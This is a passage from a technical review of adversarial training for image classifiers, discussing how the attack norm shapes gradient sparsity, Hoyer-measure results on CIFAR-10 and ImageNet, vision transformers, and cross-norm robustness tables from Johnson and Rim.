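The first term is the dual norm of the gradient, averaged over the data. The second measures complexity through the Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$, which is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network of any width can represent $f$. The constant $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight-decay coefficient to the radius. For a linear function and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the sum is $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$. Gradient descent on a linear classifier also led to a mixture of these two norms, but there the $\ell_2$ part came from the optimiser.

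The theorem assumes that inputs come from a bounded region, that each class has a continuous density, and that data has some chance of falling in every part of the region. A change in the output can change the loss by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and constant predictions must be clearly worse than the best ones. Training must also reach the minimum or come close enough to it, but the choice of optimiser made a difference in the network experiments described earlier.

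The most restrictive assumption is that some function of finite complexity achieves the lowest expected loss. Lunk and colleagues allow the logistic loss, but it is strictly convex, so at most one function can achieve the minimum. With no other minimisers to select, the attack norm has no effect on the limit. With the absolute loss, there can be many minimisers, since every output between 0 and 1 gives the same expected loss wherever the two labels are equally likely. But the functions are continuous, so they can reach the minimum only if such regions separate those where label 1 is likelier from those where label 0 is. The theorem therefore explains the effect of the attack norm only for data of this rather special kind.

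Lunk and colleagues illustrated the effect of the attack norm with 1,000 two-dimensional points, generated so that both labels were equally likely inside a central square. After ordinary training, the decision boundary curved through the square to fit individual points. After training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, so only one entry of the gradient was far from zero there. After training against $\ell_2$ attacks, it crossed the square roughly diagonally. Because they used the logistic loss, these patterns reflect the penalty at a finite radius, where the attack norm still matters, rather than the limit in the theorem.

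### Are the gradients actually sparse?

Researchers often display a network's gradient as a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels that most influence the prediction. The maps of adversarially trained networks look cleaner than those of ordinary ones, and Lunk and colleagues measured the difference on deep networks that their theorem doesn't cover. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per setting, and used existing ResNet50 networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

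In both cases, even a small $\ell_\infty$ training radius greatly reduced the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed close to that of ordinary training. More of the gradient's entries also fell below fixed thresholds. This is weak evidence of sparsity, because shrinking every entry by the same factor would have the same effect.

The Hoyer measure avoids this problem. For a vector $v$ with $d$ entries, it is

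$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d-1},$$

which is 1 if only one entry is nonzero, 0 if all entries have the same absolute value, and unaffected by scale. It rose with the training radius on both datasets. When Lunk and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ attacks instead, it didn't change significantly and even fell slightly as the radius grew. Changing the weight decay also made little difference. This comparison is the best evidence that the attack norm itself causes the extra sparsity.

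The size of the effect is less impressive. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, the Hoyer measure was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with Lunk and colleagues' own objective. A vector of independent Gaussian numbers would score about 0.21, so adversarial training took the gradients from unusually even to about as uneven as random noise. On ImageNet, very few entries of the adversarially trained network's gradients were exactly zero, though most were very small.

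In an earlier experiment, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) penalised the gradient directly, training VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on either its $\ell_1$ norm or its squared $\ell_2$ norm. Under one-step $\ell_\infty$ attacks of two pixel levels, the $\ell_1$-penalised networks tended to be more robust, as the dual-norm account predicts. Attacks designed for these networks also tended to transfer less well to other networks. But the $\ell_1$-penalised networks did not have significantly sparser gradients than the $\ell_2$-penalised ones.

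Ross doesn't report sparsity figures, and the comparison leaves out undefended networks, so it doesn't directly contradict the later results. Ross concluded that sparse gradients may be neither fully achievable nor desirable for complex images. One possible reason comes from the linear theory, in which gradient descent under $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives two identical features equal weights instead of dropping one. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical. The outcome may differ where features have individual meanings. Ross cites a study of patients with sepsis in which an $\ell_1$ gradient penalty did produce locally sparse models of mortality risk, which were also more consistent with clinical knowledge.

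Gradient penalties also have a weakness because they are local. In a small two-dimensional problem, Ross found that an overly strong gradient penalty produced areas of zero gradient, usually near the edges of the training data. Penalising second derivatives avoided this.

### Transformers that become linear

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and combine them in weighted averages. The weights, known as attention, depend on the image, so the model is nonlinear. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that adversarial training can remove this nonlinearity in a simplified transformer. Perturbations of moderate radius cancel the differences that the attention would learn from, so all patches keep nearly equal weights.

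With equal attention weights, the score is $v\cdot\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average patch and $v$ is a vector of learned weights. An attacker who may change every patch by $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by exactly $\varepsilon\|v\|_p$, so the linear account applies. At smaller radii the attention does learn, and the paper only bounds the fall in the margin by a multiple of $\varepsilon\|v\|_2$. If the radius is at least as large as the signal that distinguishes the classes, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

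The paper covers other norms only by converting them to $\ell_2$ attacks with a larger radius, as described earlier, so it doesn't predict which weights each norm favours. (The inequality it prints for the conversion has the two norms the wrong way round.)

### Training in one norm and testing in another

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tested networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, with an $\ell_2$ radius equal to 7.5% of each image's $\ell_2$ norm, or about 0.69. One network was trained with ordinary adversarial training, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent per attack. Another was trained with a penalty that takes less computation. It penalizes the network's response along a few sensitive directions, which the method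 computes from the hidden units' activations without input gradients. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Test attack | No adversarial training | 40-step $\ell_2$ training | Cheaper penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, 7.5% of the image's norm | 88.4% | 96.6% | 94.9% |
| $\ell_2$, 15% of the image's norm | 17.5% | 76.0% | 60.3% |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.025 | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
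| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.05 | 90.3% | 97.4% | 95.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.1 | 25.0% | 88.7% | 70.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.15 | 0.0% | 47.8% | 12.6% |

Much of the robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks carried over to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With 784 pixels, an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.69 contains every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation only up to a radius of about 0.025. At four times that radius, the network with 40-step training still classified 88.7% of the digits correctly. The gradient account partly explains this. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is at most 28 times its $\ell_2$ norm, so training that shrinks the $\ell_2$ norm also lowers the upper bound on the damage from $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

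We can't tell from the experiment how much the mismatch reduced robustness, because none of the networks were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Johnson and Rim also warn against comparing the $\ell_2$ rows directly with the $\ell_\infty$ rows, since an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.1 can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 2.8.

The last column shows the effect of making a local description of the network cover a larger region. The penalty requiring less computation matched 40-step training up to an $\ell_2$ radius of about 1.2% of the image's norm, where even the undefended network kept 99.1% accuracy. It trailed by 16 percentage points at a radius of 15%, and by 35 points under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.15. Johnson and Rim attribute the decline to larger perturbations leaving the region where their description of the network holds. The gradient approximation fails for a ReLU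 network in the same way.
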